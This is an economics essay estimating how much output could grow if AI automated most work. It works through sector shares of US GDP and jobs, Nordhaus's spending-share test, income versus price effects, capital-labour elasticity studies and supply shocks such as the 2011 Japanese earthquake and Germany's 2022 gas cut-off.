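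Arts, entertainment and recreation, the sector that includes orchestras and professional sport, would add only about one percentage point of GDP.

The five sectors account for a third of jobs but less than a fifth of GDP. Pay in hotels and restaurants is low, many of the jobs are part-time, and other parts of the economy use far more capital per worker. The share of activities resisting automation is therefore much larger when measured by employment than by value added.

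Most American schoolteachers are missing from the table because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts public schools and public hospitals under state and local government, which has another 12.1 per cent of jobs. Self-employed builders and hairdressers are missing too, because the bureau counts all self-employed workers in a separate category, which has 5.8 per cent of jobs.

Official projections show these sectors growing. The bureau expects private health care and social assistance to add 2.2 million jobs by 2035, about 37 per cent of all new jobs, and AI to reduce demand for workers in sales, design and administrative support. But it attributes the growth in care to an ageing population and chronic illness, not to any finding about what machines can do. It also assumes gradual change in every sector. Retail is the only private sector projected to lose jobs, and its loss is just 0.2 per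 cent over ten years. The projections therefore cannot show which jobs would survive near-full automation.

### The ceiling with real shares

At σ = 0.5, if workers stay in their current activities, the ceiling is one divided by the resisting activities' share of cost. Their share of GDP can serve as a proxy for their share of cost. If workers can move into the resisting activities, the ceiling rises by a factor of one divided by those activities' share of jobs.

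The five sectors account for 18.2 per cent of GDP but already employ a third of all workers, so their workforce can only triple. If their share of jobs were assumed to equal their share of GDP, their workforce could grow 5.5-fold, and the ceiling when workers can move into these sectors would be 30-fold instead of 17-fold.

| Activities that resist | Share of GDP | Share of jobs | Ceiling, workers stay | Ceiling, workers move |
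|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow list: private health care, social assistance and education | 8.7% | 16.1% | 11-fold | 71-fold |
| All five private sectors | 18.2% | 33.2% | 5.5-fold | 17-fold |
| Broad list: the five sectors plus state and local government | About 25% | 45.3% | 4-fold | 9-fold |

The 25 per cent figure is a rough estimate. It assumes that value added per job is the same in state and local government as in private health care and education.

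If workers can move, going from the narrow list to the broad one lowers the ceiling by a factor of eight. If the economy took 30 years to reach its ceiling, average growth would be about 15 per cent a year with the narrow list and 7.6 per cent with the broad one. Both rates are far above today's 2 per cent, but they require machines to become almost infinitely productive at everything else within those 30 years. If workers cannot move, average growth with the broad list would be less than 5 per cent.

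### Why sector totals mislead

Sector totals count all of a hospital's work as resistant to automation, although machines may take over much of the billing, shift scheduling, supply ordering and scan reading. They also leave out work at software companies that may resist automation, such as reassuring a nervous client or replacing a broken server.

Suppose that machines could do 40 per cent of the work in the five sectors, measured by cost, while people kept 10 per cent of the work everywhere else. Work that resists automation would then make up 11 per cent of GDP inside the five sectors and 8 per cent outside them. The total, 19 per cent, is almost the same as before, but more than two-fifths of it would be in sectors that looked fully automatable.

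The ceiling on output depends on how work that resists automation is spread across firms, as well as on its total. If every firm has some, buyers cannot avoid it by switching to other goods, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.3, matters more than the elasticity between goods. If workers stay where they are, a resisting share of 19 per cent allows output to rise about fivefold when the elasticity (σ) is 0.5, but only twofold when it is 0.3.

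Value added also understates how much people spend on services. The drugs, scanners and buildings that a hospital buys count towards other sectors, so Americans spend a much larger part of their income on health care than the 7.6 per cent in the table. If machines made drugs and scanners nearly free, patients would save that part of the bill but would still pay for the nurses.

### Is most of the economy out of reach?

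Goldin thinks the gains from AI will be small because it will do little for productivity in much of the economy, including child and elderly care, construction, hospitality and personalised services. AI could help manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, but these make up only about 20 per cent of the American and British economies. Even if AI doubled their productivity, he says, total output would rise by only 20 per cent.

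If anything, that figure is too high, because it assumes that doubling the amount of legal advice doubles its value. At σ = 0.5, the gain would be 11 per cent if workers stayed in their current sectors and 13 per cent if they moved between sectors. Making those sectors infinitely productive would raise output by 25 per cent without movement and by 56 per cent with it. So economic growth will not take off if 80 per cent of the economy really cannot be automated.

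But Goldin's examples add up to far less than 80 per cent of the economy. The sectors that contain care, construction, hospitality and personal services produce about 17 per cent of GDP. Adding the 20 per cent that he expects AI to help still leaves over 60 per cent unaccounted for. Much of this is retail, transport, office administration, government and software, and AI can presumably do a good deal for software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects AI to reduce demand for labour in sales and administrative support.

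Goldin also reports his research group's estimate that up to half of all jobs in the two countries are vulnerable to automation. These jobs are not yet automated, but if machines took over half of the economy's work, measured by cost, and became infinitely productive at it, output could double even without workers moving to other work, which is far from 20 per cent.

He is more persuasive when he argues that AI could enlarge the sectors that resist automation. If AI helps doctors manage diabetes and other chronic diseases long before anyone can treat dementia, people will live longer and more of them will need care. More workers and public money would then go into elderly care, where productivity rises slowly.

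Optimists reply that AI will shrink the list by doing research. According to Understanding AI, Tom Davidson expects human-level AI to supply billions of virtual researchers, who could improve robots as well as software. The article points out that this assumes robotics is held back more by a lack of intelligence than by a lack of real-world experiments. A virtual researcher may design a better gripper in a minute, but a person or machine still has to build it and test it on a few thousand taps. Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's work and found his forecast of 30 per cent growth implausible, but accepted that robots able to match people mentally and physically could bring "really rapid growth".

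Robots that could build houses and run hotels and kitchens would remove two of the five sectors from the list. The remaining three, care, teaching and other services, account for 11 per cent of GDP and a fifth of jobs. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 17-fold to 46-fold if workers could move, and from 5.5-fold to 9-fold if they could not. Raising it further would depend much more on whether parents, patients and pupils would accept a machine.

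## Spending and prices across sectors since 1929

Since 1929, some goods and services have become far cheaper relative to others, and American statistics record how people changed their spending. Nobody can observe how much care or teaching people would buy if machines made almost everything else, but these price changes gave consumers a milder version of that choice. σ, here the elasticity of substitution between goods, is below one if the categories that became cheaper lost share of spending, and above one if they gained it.

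### From prices to spending shares

With CES preferences, the ratio in which people buy two goods depends on their relative price:

C₁/C₂ = constant × (p₁/p₂)^(−σ)

Here C stands for quantities and p for prices. Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ turns quantities into spending:

spending on good 1 / spending on good 2 = constant × (p₁/p₂)^(1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, a good whose relative price falls by three-quarters loses half of its spending relative to the other good.

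To connect prices with productivity, Nordhaus supposes that both sectors draw on the same inputs and that competition keeps prices in line with costs. Each price then falls, relative to wages, at the rate of productivity growth in its sector, h₁ or h₂. This gives the rule behind his example of information and handicrafts: the log ratio of the two shares changes each year by

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

Since total growth is a share-weighted average of productivity growth in each sector, the rule also shows how quickly the Baumol effect slows growth. If σ is the same for every pair of sectors, the shift in shares changes total growth each year by

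(σ − 1) × V

where V is the variance of productivity growth across sectors, with the same weights. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so doubling all the gaps between sectors makes the slowdown four times as fast.

If productivity growth in a typical sector is 2 percentage points above or below the average, and σ is 0.8, overall growth slows by 0.008 points a year, or 0.4 points over 50 years. If AI widened the typical gap from the average to 10 points, overall growth would start higher but at first slow by 0.2 points a year. A small Baumol effect in the past is therefore weak evidence that the effect would be small during a take-off.

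### Nordhaus's test on American consumers

Nordhaus applied the share rule to official data on American consumption, which cover 89 categories, from owner-occupied housing to food produced and eaten on farms. Only 48 categories go back to 1929, and his most recent period, 1990–2013, has 90. For each period he regressed the change in the log of a category's spending share on the change in the log of its relative price. The coefficient estimates 1 − σ.

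The coefficients below come from his January 2017 revision. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence ranges, calculated from his t-statistics.

| Period | Observations | Coefficient | Implied σ | Range for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 48 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| 1948–1969 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Below 0 to 0.8 |
| 1969–1990 | 83 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| 1990–2013 | 90 | −0.17 | 1.17 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
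| 1929–1969 | 48 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| 1969–2012 | 83 | −0.02 | 1.02 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 1929–2012 | 48 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Four shorter periods, pooled | 246 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Nordhaus published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. The archive for that version, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), contains the spreadsheet that the 2017 revision cites as the source of this regression. The file dates from June 2014, so the coefficients probably did not change.

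Nordhaus concludes that substitution between consumer goods is generally inelastic, meaning that σ is below one. The full-period and pooled estimates barely support this, since the upper ends of both ranges are just below one. The pooled result also depends a good deal on 1948–1969, the only one of the four shorter periods with a significant coefficient. His table gives 1929–1948 a P-value of 0.012, which would make it significant too, but that is hard to reconcile with its t-statistic of 1.10. These data show no sign of complementarity since 1969.

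The coefficient for the whole period, 0.44, is also higher than for either half (0.15 and −0.02). If buyers were only responding to prices, one would expect it to fall between the two. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. Some categories may also have become steadily more expensive and more popular for separate reasons, with the correlation clearest over the full 83 years.

### What the conversion to σ assumes

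Subtracting the coefficient from one gives σ only if several assumptions hold. The first is that one number can describe substitution among housing, petrol, cinema tickets and everything else. Nordhaus notes that with many goods, the test measures an average price elasticity, which plays the same role as σ in the two-good case.

He also assumes that technology drives relative prices, and that nothing affecting technology also affects what people want to buy. An ageing population breaks this assumption if it raises demand for nursing and, because nurses are scarce, raises its price too. Nursing's price and share of spending would then rise together even if buyers were quite willing to substitute, and the estimate of σ would be too low.

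Random errors in measured prices bias the coefficient towards zero, and so the estimate of σ towards one. True complementarity could therefore be stronger than the table suggests. For example, when Nordhaus wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for improvements in the quality of mobile phones, although a phone had come to include a camera that might have cost $100 to $200 on its own.

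Finally, Nordhaus assumes that the categories people buy more of as they get richer are no more likely than others to rise in price. This is his most doubtful assumption, because people have bought more of many services as they got richer, and the prices of those services have risen.

### How large the drag has been

In the 2015 version of his paper, Nordhaus multiplies changes in spending shares by changes in prices for 12 industries with reliable data. He estimates that shifting shares reduced growth in American consumption by 0.098 per cent a year. Without motor fuel, the reduction is 0.015 per cent.

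Most of the measured drag comes from petrol. Drivers keep buying it when the price jumps, which is a case of low substitution, but it reflects the oil market more than any lack of progress in services. The 12 industries made up about a third of GDP in 2012. They include food, housing, electricity, new cars, medicines and tobacco, but leave out health care, education and restaurants, where output is hard to measure. The calculation is therefore of little use for judging the sectors that Baumol was worried about.

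Nordhaus attributes the small size of the Baumol effect to fast-improving and slow-improving industries having kept roughly the same shares for two decades. His estimate of σ for 1990–2013 is 1.17, which suggests that categories that became cheaper were, if anything, gaining share. On this evidence, the effect had more or less stopped slowing growth through consumer prices by 2013. That could change if productivity growth rates moved further apart, because the drag depends on their variance as well as on σ.

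### Information goods and computers

Information technology is the sector in these data that comes closest to AI-like progress. Nordhaus looked separately at six information technology categories, including internet access, telephones and information equipment. As a group, they became cheaper and gained share of spending in every period, which suggests a σ above one. The individual categories showed no consistent pattern, however, with three gaining share between 1990 and 2012 and three losing it.

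Applying the share rule to single categories shows why such cases are hard to interpret. Information equipment became about 21 per cent cheaper a year relative to other consumption, and its share grew by 4.7 per cent a year, which implies a σ of about 1.2. The figure for video equipment is about 0.8. For internet access it is 5.6, which is too high to be a plausible response to price. It reflects the spread of internet connections, which few households had in 1990 and most had by 2012. For photographic equipment the figure is below zero, which is impossible for σ. This result arose because people had begun taking pictures with their phones.

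Jones and Tonetti report that the share of income in American private business that owners earn from their computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. They regard the fall as exactly what one would expect if the elasticity were below one. Nordhaus finds a similar change when he applies the share test to firms' capital. The implied elasticity for computers drops from 1.05 in 1989–2000 to 0.60 in 2000–2015.

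The fall in the computer share is evidence for complementarity, but only mild complementarity. If computers became 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to everything else, a fall from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent over about 23 years implies a σ of 0.84. With a σ of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, the share would have dropped below 1 per cent. Their model can account for the difference, because computers also took over new tasks during those years, which kept their share up. We therefore cannot infer the elasticity between tasks from the computer share alone, since the share also depends on how fast automation spread.

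The late 1990s are also hard to explain with a constant σ, because computers' share rose while their prices were still falling. Jones and Tonetti took the series from a 2024 release, so it omits most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which could push the share up again.

### How rising income can look like low substitution

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, services rose from 45.7 per cent of American consumer spending in 1959 to 67.7 per cent in 2009. The bureau attributes this partly to prices, which rose faster for services than for goods.

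Changes in relative prices cannot fully explain the shift in spending towards services unless σ is very low. Spending on services rose 2.5-fold relative to spending on goods, or by about 1.8 per cent a year. With Nordhaus's pooled σ of 0.81, the price of services relative to goods would have had to rise by almost 10 per cent a year to produce that shift, or more than 100-fold over 50 years. Even with σ at zero, it would have had to rise 2.5-fold.

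The obvious alternative is that people who get richer want more services. To allow for this, the share rule needs a second term:

growth of the share ratio = (1 − σ) × growth of the relative price + d × growth of income

Here d is the percentage by which spending on services rises relative to spending on goods when real income rises by 1 per cent and prices stay the same.

Suppose that σ is one, so that prices do not affect spending shares, and that d is 0.5. Incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, and services become 2 per cent more expensive each year relative to goods. Spending on services then rises by 1 per cent a year relative to spending on goods, entirely because of income growth. A researcher who ignored income would see relative spending rising half as fast as relative prices and wrongly conclude that σ is 0.5.

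A forecast depends on which of the two explanations is right. The table uses Nordhaus's example of information and handicrafts again to compare an economy with only a price effect and one with only an income effect.

| | σ = 0.5, no income effect | σ = 1, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 5% | 5% |
| Growth after 20 years | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Growth after 50 years | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Growth after 100 years | 0.1% | 1.8% |
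| Output after 100 years | 3.9-fold | 20-fold |

Growth slows in both economies, as Baumol feared. Output can never rise more than fourfold with the price effect, but it has no ceiling with the income effect, because spending moves towards handicrafts only as long as people keep getting richer. Someone who mistook the income effect for the price effect would greatly underestimate how far automation could raise output.

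### Separating income from prices

Economists who study structural change, the movement of work and spending from farming to manufacturing and then to services, have tried to measure the effects of relative prices and income. Their early models each included only one of the two. In Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides's 2007 model, only relative prices matter and σ is below one, so workers gradually move to the sectors with the slowest productivity growth. In Piyabha Kongsamut, Sergio Rebelo and Danyang Xie's 2001 model, only income matters.

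Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, estimated a model that allows for both, using American data from 1947 to 2010. They divided consumption into food, manufactured goods and services. In the model, households need a minimum amount of food, equal to 81 per cent of what they bought in 1947 and 62 per cent of what they bought in 2010, and they spend a larger share of their budget on services as they get richer.

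They estimate σ at 0.85, with a standard error of 0.06, and find that income effects matter more than price effects. When they held relative prices at their 1947 level and changed only income, the model still reproduced most of the movement in spending shares. With only prices changing, the predicted shares moved in the wrong direction. Fixing σ at one barely changed the fit, but removing the income effects made it much worse.

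Once the model allows for income, American consumer spending gives little reason to think that σ is far below one. The 0.85 is not strictly an elasticity of substitution because, as Herrendorf and his co-authors point out, the two are equal only when there are no income effects.

In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2020; published in *Econometrica* in 2021), Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri used data from 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India. They estimate that income effects account for over 73 per cent of the within-country shifts in employment between sectors that their model predicts. Prices still play a part, because they regard a σ below one as the realistic case. Timo Boppart had earlier concluded from American data that income and prices contributed about equally.

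Comin and his co-authors disagree with the earlier studies about whether income effects fade as countries get rich. In the type of model that Herrendorf and his co-authors used, these effects fade because a minimum amount of food matters less and less as a household gets richer. Comin and his co-authors found no such fading. When they split observations from rich countries between 1970 and 2005 into a richer and a poorer half, the effect of income on the shares was statistically the same in both. They found similar effects among American households in different income brackets, and in India. If they are right, demand will keep shifting towards services even at incomes far above today's.

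Their model also changes which sector is predicted to limit growth eventually. In Ngai and Pissarides's model it is the sector with the slowest productivity growth, whereas in their model, if σ is below one and all sectors use capital to the same extent, it is the sector with the lowest productivity growth relative to its income elasticity. Elderly care could therefore come to dominate spending even if its productivity grew faster than some other sector's, provided demand for it rose strongly enough with income.

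Alder, Boppart and Mueller, in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, note that researchers disagree about whether stable preferences can explain the long-run pattern at all. If tastes have changed, for example because families became smaller or more women took paid jobs, then income and prices explain less of the pattern than models that assume stable preferences suggest.

### Two meanings of "services"

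Herrendorf and his co-authors got very different values of σ from the same underlying data when they changed the definition of a sector. They estimated σ at 0.85 when they assigned the full price of each purchase to one sector, so that a cotton shirt counted as a manufactured good. When they instead divided the price among the sectors that added value, with the cotton counted under agriculture, the sewing under manufacturing and the shop's work under services, the estimate was 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

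The figure is low because the quantities of services and manufacturing value added in consumption stayed in nearly the same ratio between 1947 and 2010, even though the price of services value added rose greatly relative to that of manufacturing. Income effects also mattered less under this definition.

The two results are compatible because buyers can switch between products more easily than producers can change what goes into them. Someone who finds restaurants expensive can buy a better cooker instead. But making and selling the cooker also takes designers, lorry drivers and shop staff, so the switch reduces reliance on services by less than it seems to.

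Herrendorf and his co-authors warn against combining an elasticity from one definition with productivity figures from the other. This matters for forecasts about AI because the familiar sector figures, such as the 7.6 per cent of GDP produced by private health care and social assistance, are shares of value added and should be used with the elasticity estimate near zero. Nordhaus's test uses consumer purchases, so it should be paired with the higher estimate.

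The ceilings on output are much lower when σ is zero than when it is 0.5. If the five sectors most likely to resist automation never improved and workers could not move into them, output could not rise at all with σ at zero, however good machines became at everything else. At σ = 0.5, it could grow 5.5-fold. If workers could move into those sectors, output could triple with σ at zero, as their workforce tripled, and grow 17-fold at σ = 0.5.

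Those lower ceilings are probably too pessimistic. The estimate near zero comes from dividing the economy into three broad sectors, with software, banking, retail and nursing all counted as services. It shows that Americans did not replace services as a whole with manufactured goods as services became more expensive, but not whether they would replace one service with another, such as a visit to the doctor with a consultation by software. Comin and his co-authors find that income elasticities differ substantially within services, so a single figure for the whole sector can hide a lot of variation.

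The estimate near zero may reflect how tasks combine more than what consumers prefer. Growing cotton, sewing a shirt and selling it are steps in making one product available, much like the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, and people have combined them in nearly fixed proportions for decades. That pattern fits Jones and Tonetti's view that tasks are strong complements better than Nordhaus's consumer data does.

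## Estimates of substitution from production data and supply shocks

The American value-added data suggest that the steps of production combine in nearly fixed proportions. If they do, the same pattern should appear within individual firms. Some economists test this by comparing how firms mix machines, workers and materials at different prices. Others study what happens when an earthquake or a war suddenly takes away a supplier.

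Most of their estimates of σ lie between zero and 0.7, which is a wide range for judging how far unautomated work limits output. If machines become infinitely productive at 95 per cent of the economy's work and workers stay where they are, output rises 3.6-fold when σ between tasks is 0.3, but about 1,100-fold when it is 0.7.

### Machines and workers

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is hard to estimate from national statistics. When wages rise and firms buy more machines, the firms may be reacting to the wages, or someone may have invented a better machine. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data over time on output, inputs and their marginal products cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

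Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoided this problem by comparing American factories in different places. Wages differ between local labour markets, and the differences persist. Local wages in 1990 and 2000 had a correlation of 0.93, so a factory in a high-wage area has had years to adjust. If σ is 0.4, a factory that pays 10 per cent higher wages uses about 4 per cent more capital per worker, and its spending on capital is about 6 per cent lower relative to its wage bill.

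The estimates within plants lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.5. They would be misleading if unusual factory technology caused the high wages in some places. Oberfield and Raval therefore also made estimates using only wage differences that come from outside manufacturing, such as those due to climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. These estimates were between about 0.3 and 0.6.

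For manufacturing as a whole they get 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, goods from labour-intensive factories become dearer and customers switch to goods from factories that use more machines. Within an industry, the elasticity is a weighted average:

industry elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × response of factory size to cost

The weight χ (chi) measures how much factories differ in their use of capital, and it averages only about 0.1. With a plant elasticity of 0.4 and the 1987 cross-industry average response of 2.9, the formula gives 0.65.

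*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) reaches a much lower figure from 3,186 estimates in 121 studies. If each study gets equal weight, the average is 0.9, close to the value of one that many economic models assume. But the less precise estimates tend to be larger, which should not happen unless researchers and journals prefer some results to others. Thirty estimates also fall just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with nine just below. Correcting for this selection lowers the average to 0.5.

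Gechert and colleagues reach an estimate of 0.3 by also favouring studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use information on the return to capital. They admit that these choices are subjective. The 95 per cent range around their best estimate runs from about zero to 0.6, which includes most of Oberfield and Raval's estimates but excludes an elasticity of one.

Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti cite, comes from American industry accounts and allows for materials and services that firms buy from each other. The best-known dissenting estimate is 1.25, which Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman derived in 2014 from differences between countries in how the price of capital changed. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to assumptions about technology. Karabarbounis and Neiman assume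 that technical change is unrelated to changes in prices, an assumption Oberfield and Raval do not make. Comparisons between countries also tend to give higher values in the meta-analysis, so 1.25 is probably too high for capital in general.

### From capital and labour to tasks

None of these studies observes tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat the results as an upper bound on σ between tasks, because firms also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. Suppose that wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and that σ is 0.3. If people and machines keep the same tasks, capital per worker rises by 3 per cent. If further automation adds another 2 per cent, an economist who cannot observe the tasks will measure an elasticity of 0.5.

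The argument assumes that within any one task a machine can fully replace a person. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for an NBER conference, separates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour within a task from the elasticity between tasks. Without data on individual tasks, researchers can estimate only a mixture of the two. If substitution is easier within tasks than between them, this mixture is still an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

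Machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other within a task when the machine needs an operator, as a crane does. The measured elasticity, which combines substitution within and between tasks, may then be lower than the elasticity between tasks. In the special case where machines are no better suited to some tasks than to others, the measured elasticity equals the elasticity within tasks and can't be used to estimate substitution between them.

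Dividing work into smaller tasks, as Jones and Tonetti do, makes full replacement a more reasonable assumption. But small tasks tend to depend more on each other, so σ between them should be lower than between broad activities such as teaching and administration.

If the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, the plant estimates suggest that σ between factory tasks is at most 0.3 to 0.5. It could be lower, since a capital–labour elasticity of 0.5 is compatible with an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 or 0.1. Oberfield and Raval's figure for all of manufacturing is a looser bound than their figure for single plants, because it includes customers switching between products, which belongs to the elasticity between goods. The plant estimates provide little evidence about σ in hospitals or software companies.

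### Computers and software

In most of this research, capital means buildings, vehicles and machinery of every kind. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that such a broad category reveals little about AI. The work of Bontadini and colleagues is more relevant because it separates digital capital from the rest. They compared changes in prices with changes in cost shares for nine industries in 12 countries over two periods, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019.

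With only two inputs, capital and labour, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.54. The elasticity between information and communication technology (ICT), which here means computers, communications equipment and software, and all other inputs is 0.82. For software alone, it is 0.39.

Bontadini and colleagues also estimated a version with labour and three kinds of capital. With more than two inputs, cheaper computers may change how much other machinery a firm uses as well as how many people it employs. The estimates are therefore Morishima elasticities, which let all the inputs adjust to the new price. They all lie between 0.38 and 0.89, so the inputs are complements. The elasticity between labour and ICT is 0.59 when the price of ICT changes.

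They then simulate a fall in ICT prices of 10 per cent a year. ICT's share of cost reaches zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises. The direction of both changes follows from the estimates, but ICT's share reaches zero because the equation subtracts roughly the same number of percentage points from it every year. At a constant elasticity of 0.59, the share would fall from about 4 per cent to about 1 per cent over the same period.

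Measured ICT prices also fell by only 0.6 per cent a year in 2011–2019, so the data contain nothing close to a 10 per cent annual fall. But Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of using the most advanced AI models, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, with a margin of error from 14 to 56 per cent. They warn that official statistics count much cloud computing spending as purchases of services instead of capital, which biases the estimated elasticities downwards. They also left out the information industry, where much of the AI investment is.

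Jerbashian reports a conflicting result in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*. The paper finds that ICT capital and intellectual property (IP) capital, which includes software and research, together substitute for labour with an elasticity above one, while traditional capital is a complement. The data cover nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and come from the same family of industry accounts that Bontadini and colleagues used, but Jerbashian estimated the elasticities for total industrial output and grouped capital differently.

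The disagreement matters because growth could keep rising if the elasticity between digital capital and labour stayed above one. Jerbashian's result may only reflect computers taking over new tasks, which can look like easy substitution even if the tasks are strong complements. Still, it is less certain that digital capital complements labour than that capital in general does.

### What a missing input costs

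Supply shocks give more direct evidence of how essential an input is. The usual rule of thumb is that if an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs, losing a tenth of it lowers output by about 0.1 per cent. The rule works for small changes. In 2019 David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed how it breaks down for large ones in an economy with many connected industries. With just two inputs in fixed supply, the correction looks like this:

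change in output ≈ s × x + ½ × s(1 − s) × (1 − 1/σ) × x²

Here s is the input's share of cost and x is the proportional change in its quantity. The first term is the rule of thumb. When σ is below one, 1 − 1/σ is negative. Because x is squared, the second term then lowers output whether the input becomes scarcer or more plentiful, so low substitution makes losses larger and gains smaller.

The approximation is inaccurate for very large changes, so the table uses the full CES function and considers an input that makes up 1 per cent of costs.

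| σ between this input and the rest | Fall in output if 30% of the input is lost | Rise in output if the input becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 30% | 0% |

Elasticities of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and 1 imply almost the same effect on output when a small input becomes somewhat scarcer, but completely different effects when it becomes unlimited. A shortage can therefore show that σ is not close to zero without showing how much an economy would gain from abundant AI.

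Baqaee and Farhi estimated that such effects almost tripled the damage that the 1970s oil shocks did to world output. Using the same method, they estimated that the Baumol effect reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by about 20 percentage points.

The effect of a supply shock also depends on where in the production chain substitution is difficult. Gosselin (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, gives an example in which two industries each combine two basic goods, and a third industry turns their outputs into a final product. Output of one basic good falls by 10 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution is one at every stage, consumption falls by 2.5 per cent. If the elasticity is close to zero in the two industries between the affected supplier and the consumer, consumption falls by nearly 10 per cent, even when easy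 substitution in the other industry keeps the average elasticity at one. An average elasticity for the whole economy could therefore hide a severe bottleneck.

In 2017, Enghin Atalay estimated that the elasticity of substitution between inputs bought from different sectors was close to zero for American industries, assuming it was the same in every industry. Gosselin studied 66 industries from 1997 to 2023 without that assumption. Within each industry and year, Gosselin checked whether spending shifted towards the inputs whose prices had risen most, as happens when inputs are complements.

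The estimates vary a good deal across industries. Assuming the same elasticity for every industry understates the effect of a severe shock to chemical products on GDP by 15 per cent, because the industries that buy chemicals cannot easily replace them. It overstates the effect of a shock to insurance companies by 41 per cent. An industry's place in the network can also change. The GDP loss from a shock to data processing and other information services nearly tripled between 1997 and 2023, as more of the economy came to rely on these services.

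### The earthquake and the gas cut-off

The March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan provided an unusually clean experiment, because the damage was not caused by changes in demand or technology. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which relied heavily on parts from Japan. In the following months, these firms' output fell roughly one-for-one with their imports, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between Japanese parts and other inputs were close to zero.

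Vasco Carvalho and co-authors found that the disruption spread through Japanese supply chains from damaged firms to their customers and suppliers, and then to those companies' own customers and suppliers. They estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth over the next year by 0.47 percentage points. So there was almost no substitution in some factories for a few months, but the national economy lost only a small part of its output over a year.

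Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 tested an economic prediction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, economists argued about how much an immediate end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany. According to Gosselin, their answers depended almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution between Russian energy and other inputs, and small changes in it greatly altered the predicted loss. Rüdiger Bachmann, Baqaee and their co-authors predicted that German GDP would fall by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Some industry leaders warned of far worse damage.

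Russia cut gas deliveries over the summer of 2022 and stopped the main pipeline flow at the end of August. Germany then used roughly a fifth less gas than before. Its economy still grew that year and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. In 2023, Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann credited several kinds of substitution. Factories switched fuels, households turned down the heating, and chemical companies imported gas-intensive products such as ammonia.

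The prediction held up well, but the shock was less severe than the one the economists had modelled. Russia stopped deliveries in stages, which gave Germany several months to fill its gas stores. Germany also bought more gas from elsewhere, and the winter was mild. The result also does not give a precise estimate of σ. If gas makes up 1 per cent of costs, using a fifth less of it lowers output by 0.7 per cent at σ = 0.1 and by 0.25 per cent at σ = 0.5, and nobody could tell these effects apart in GDP figures for a year of high inflation and rising interest rates. The episode does rule out fixed proportions between gas and everything else, which would have reduced Germany's output by a fifth.

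### Months against decades

Boehm and his co-authors measured substitution over a few months, the gas cut-off showed it over about a year, and Gosselin's estimates use year-to-year changes. Over such short periods, a factory can change suppliers or fuels, but it can rarely redesign its product. Forecasting the effects of AI over 30 years requires a long-run elasticity, which these short-run estimates don't provide.

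The studies that compare short and long horizons find that substitution gets easier with time. Using data on individual plants, Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity between capital and labour of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Their data come at five-year intervals, so even the short-run estimate covers a much longer adjustment period than the earthquake estimates do. Gechert and colleagues found that explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. Their best estimate for the long run is 0.3, and the short-run equivalent is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

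Evidence on materials supports the same conclusion. Atalay used differences in the prices that individual plants pay to estimate an elasticity of 0.65 between materials and other inputs. Oberfield and Raval used lasting differences in local wages and got estimates between 0.57 and 1.03, depending on the year. These estimates are all far above what the earthquake studies found for parts from Japan, although the inputs differ.

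Energy is the clearest case of research gradually replacing a scarce input. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found in 2021 that American firms could hardly substitute capital and labour for energy in the short run. But energy-saving technical change accelerated sharply when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, and over the long run the economy could save a good deal of energy.

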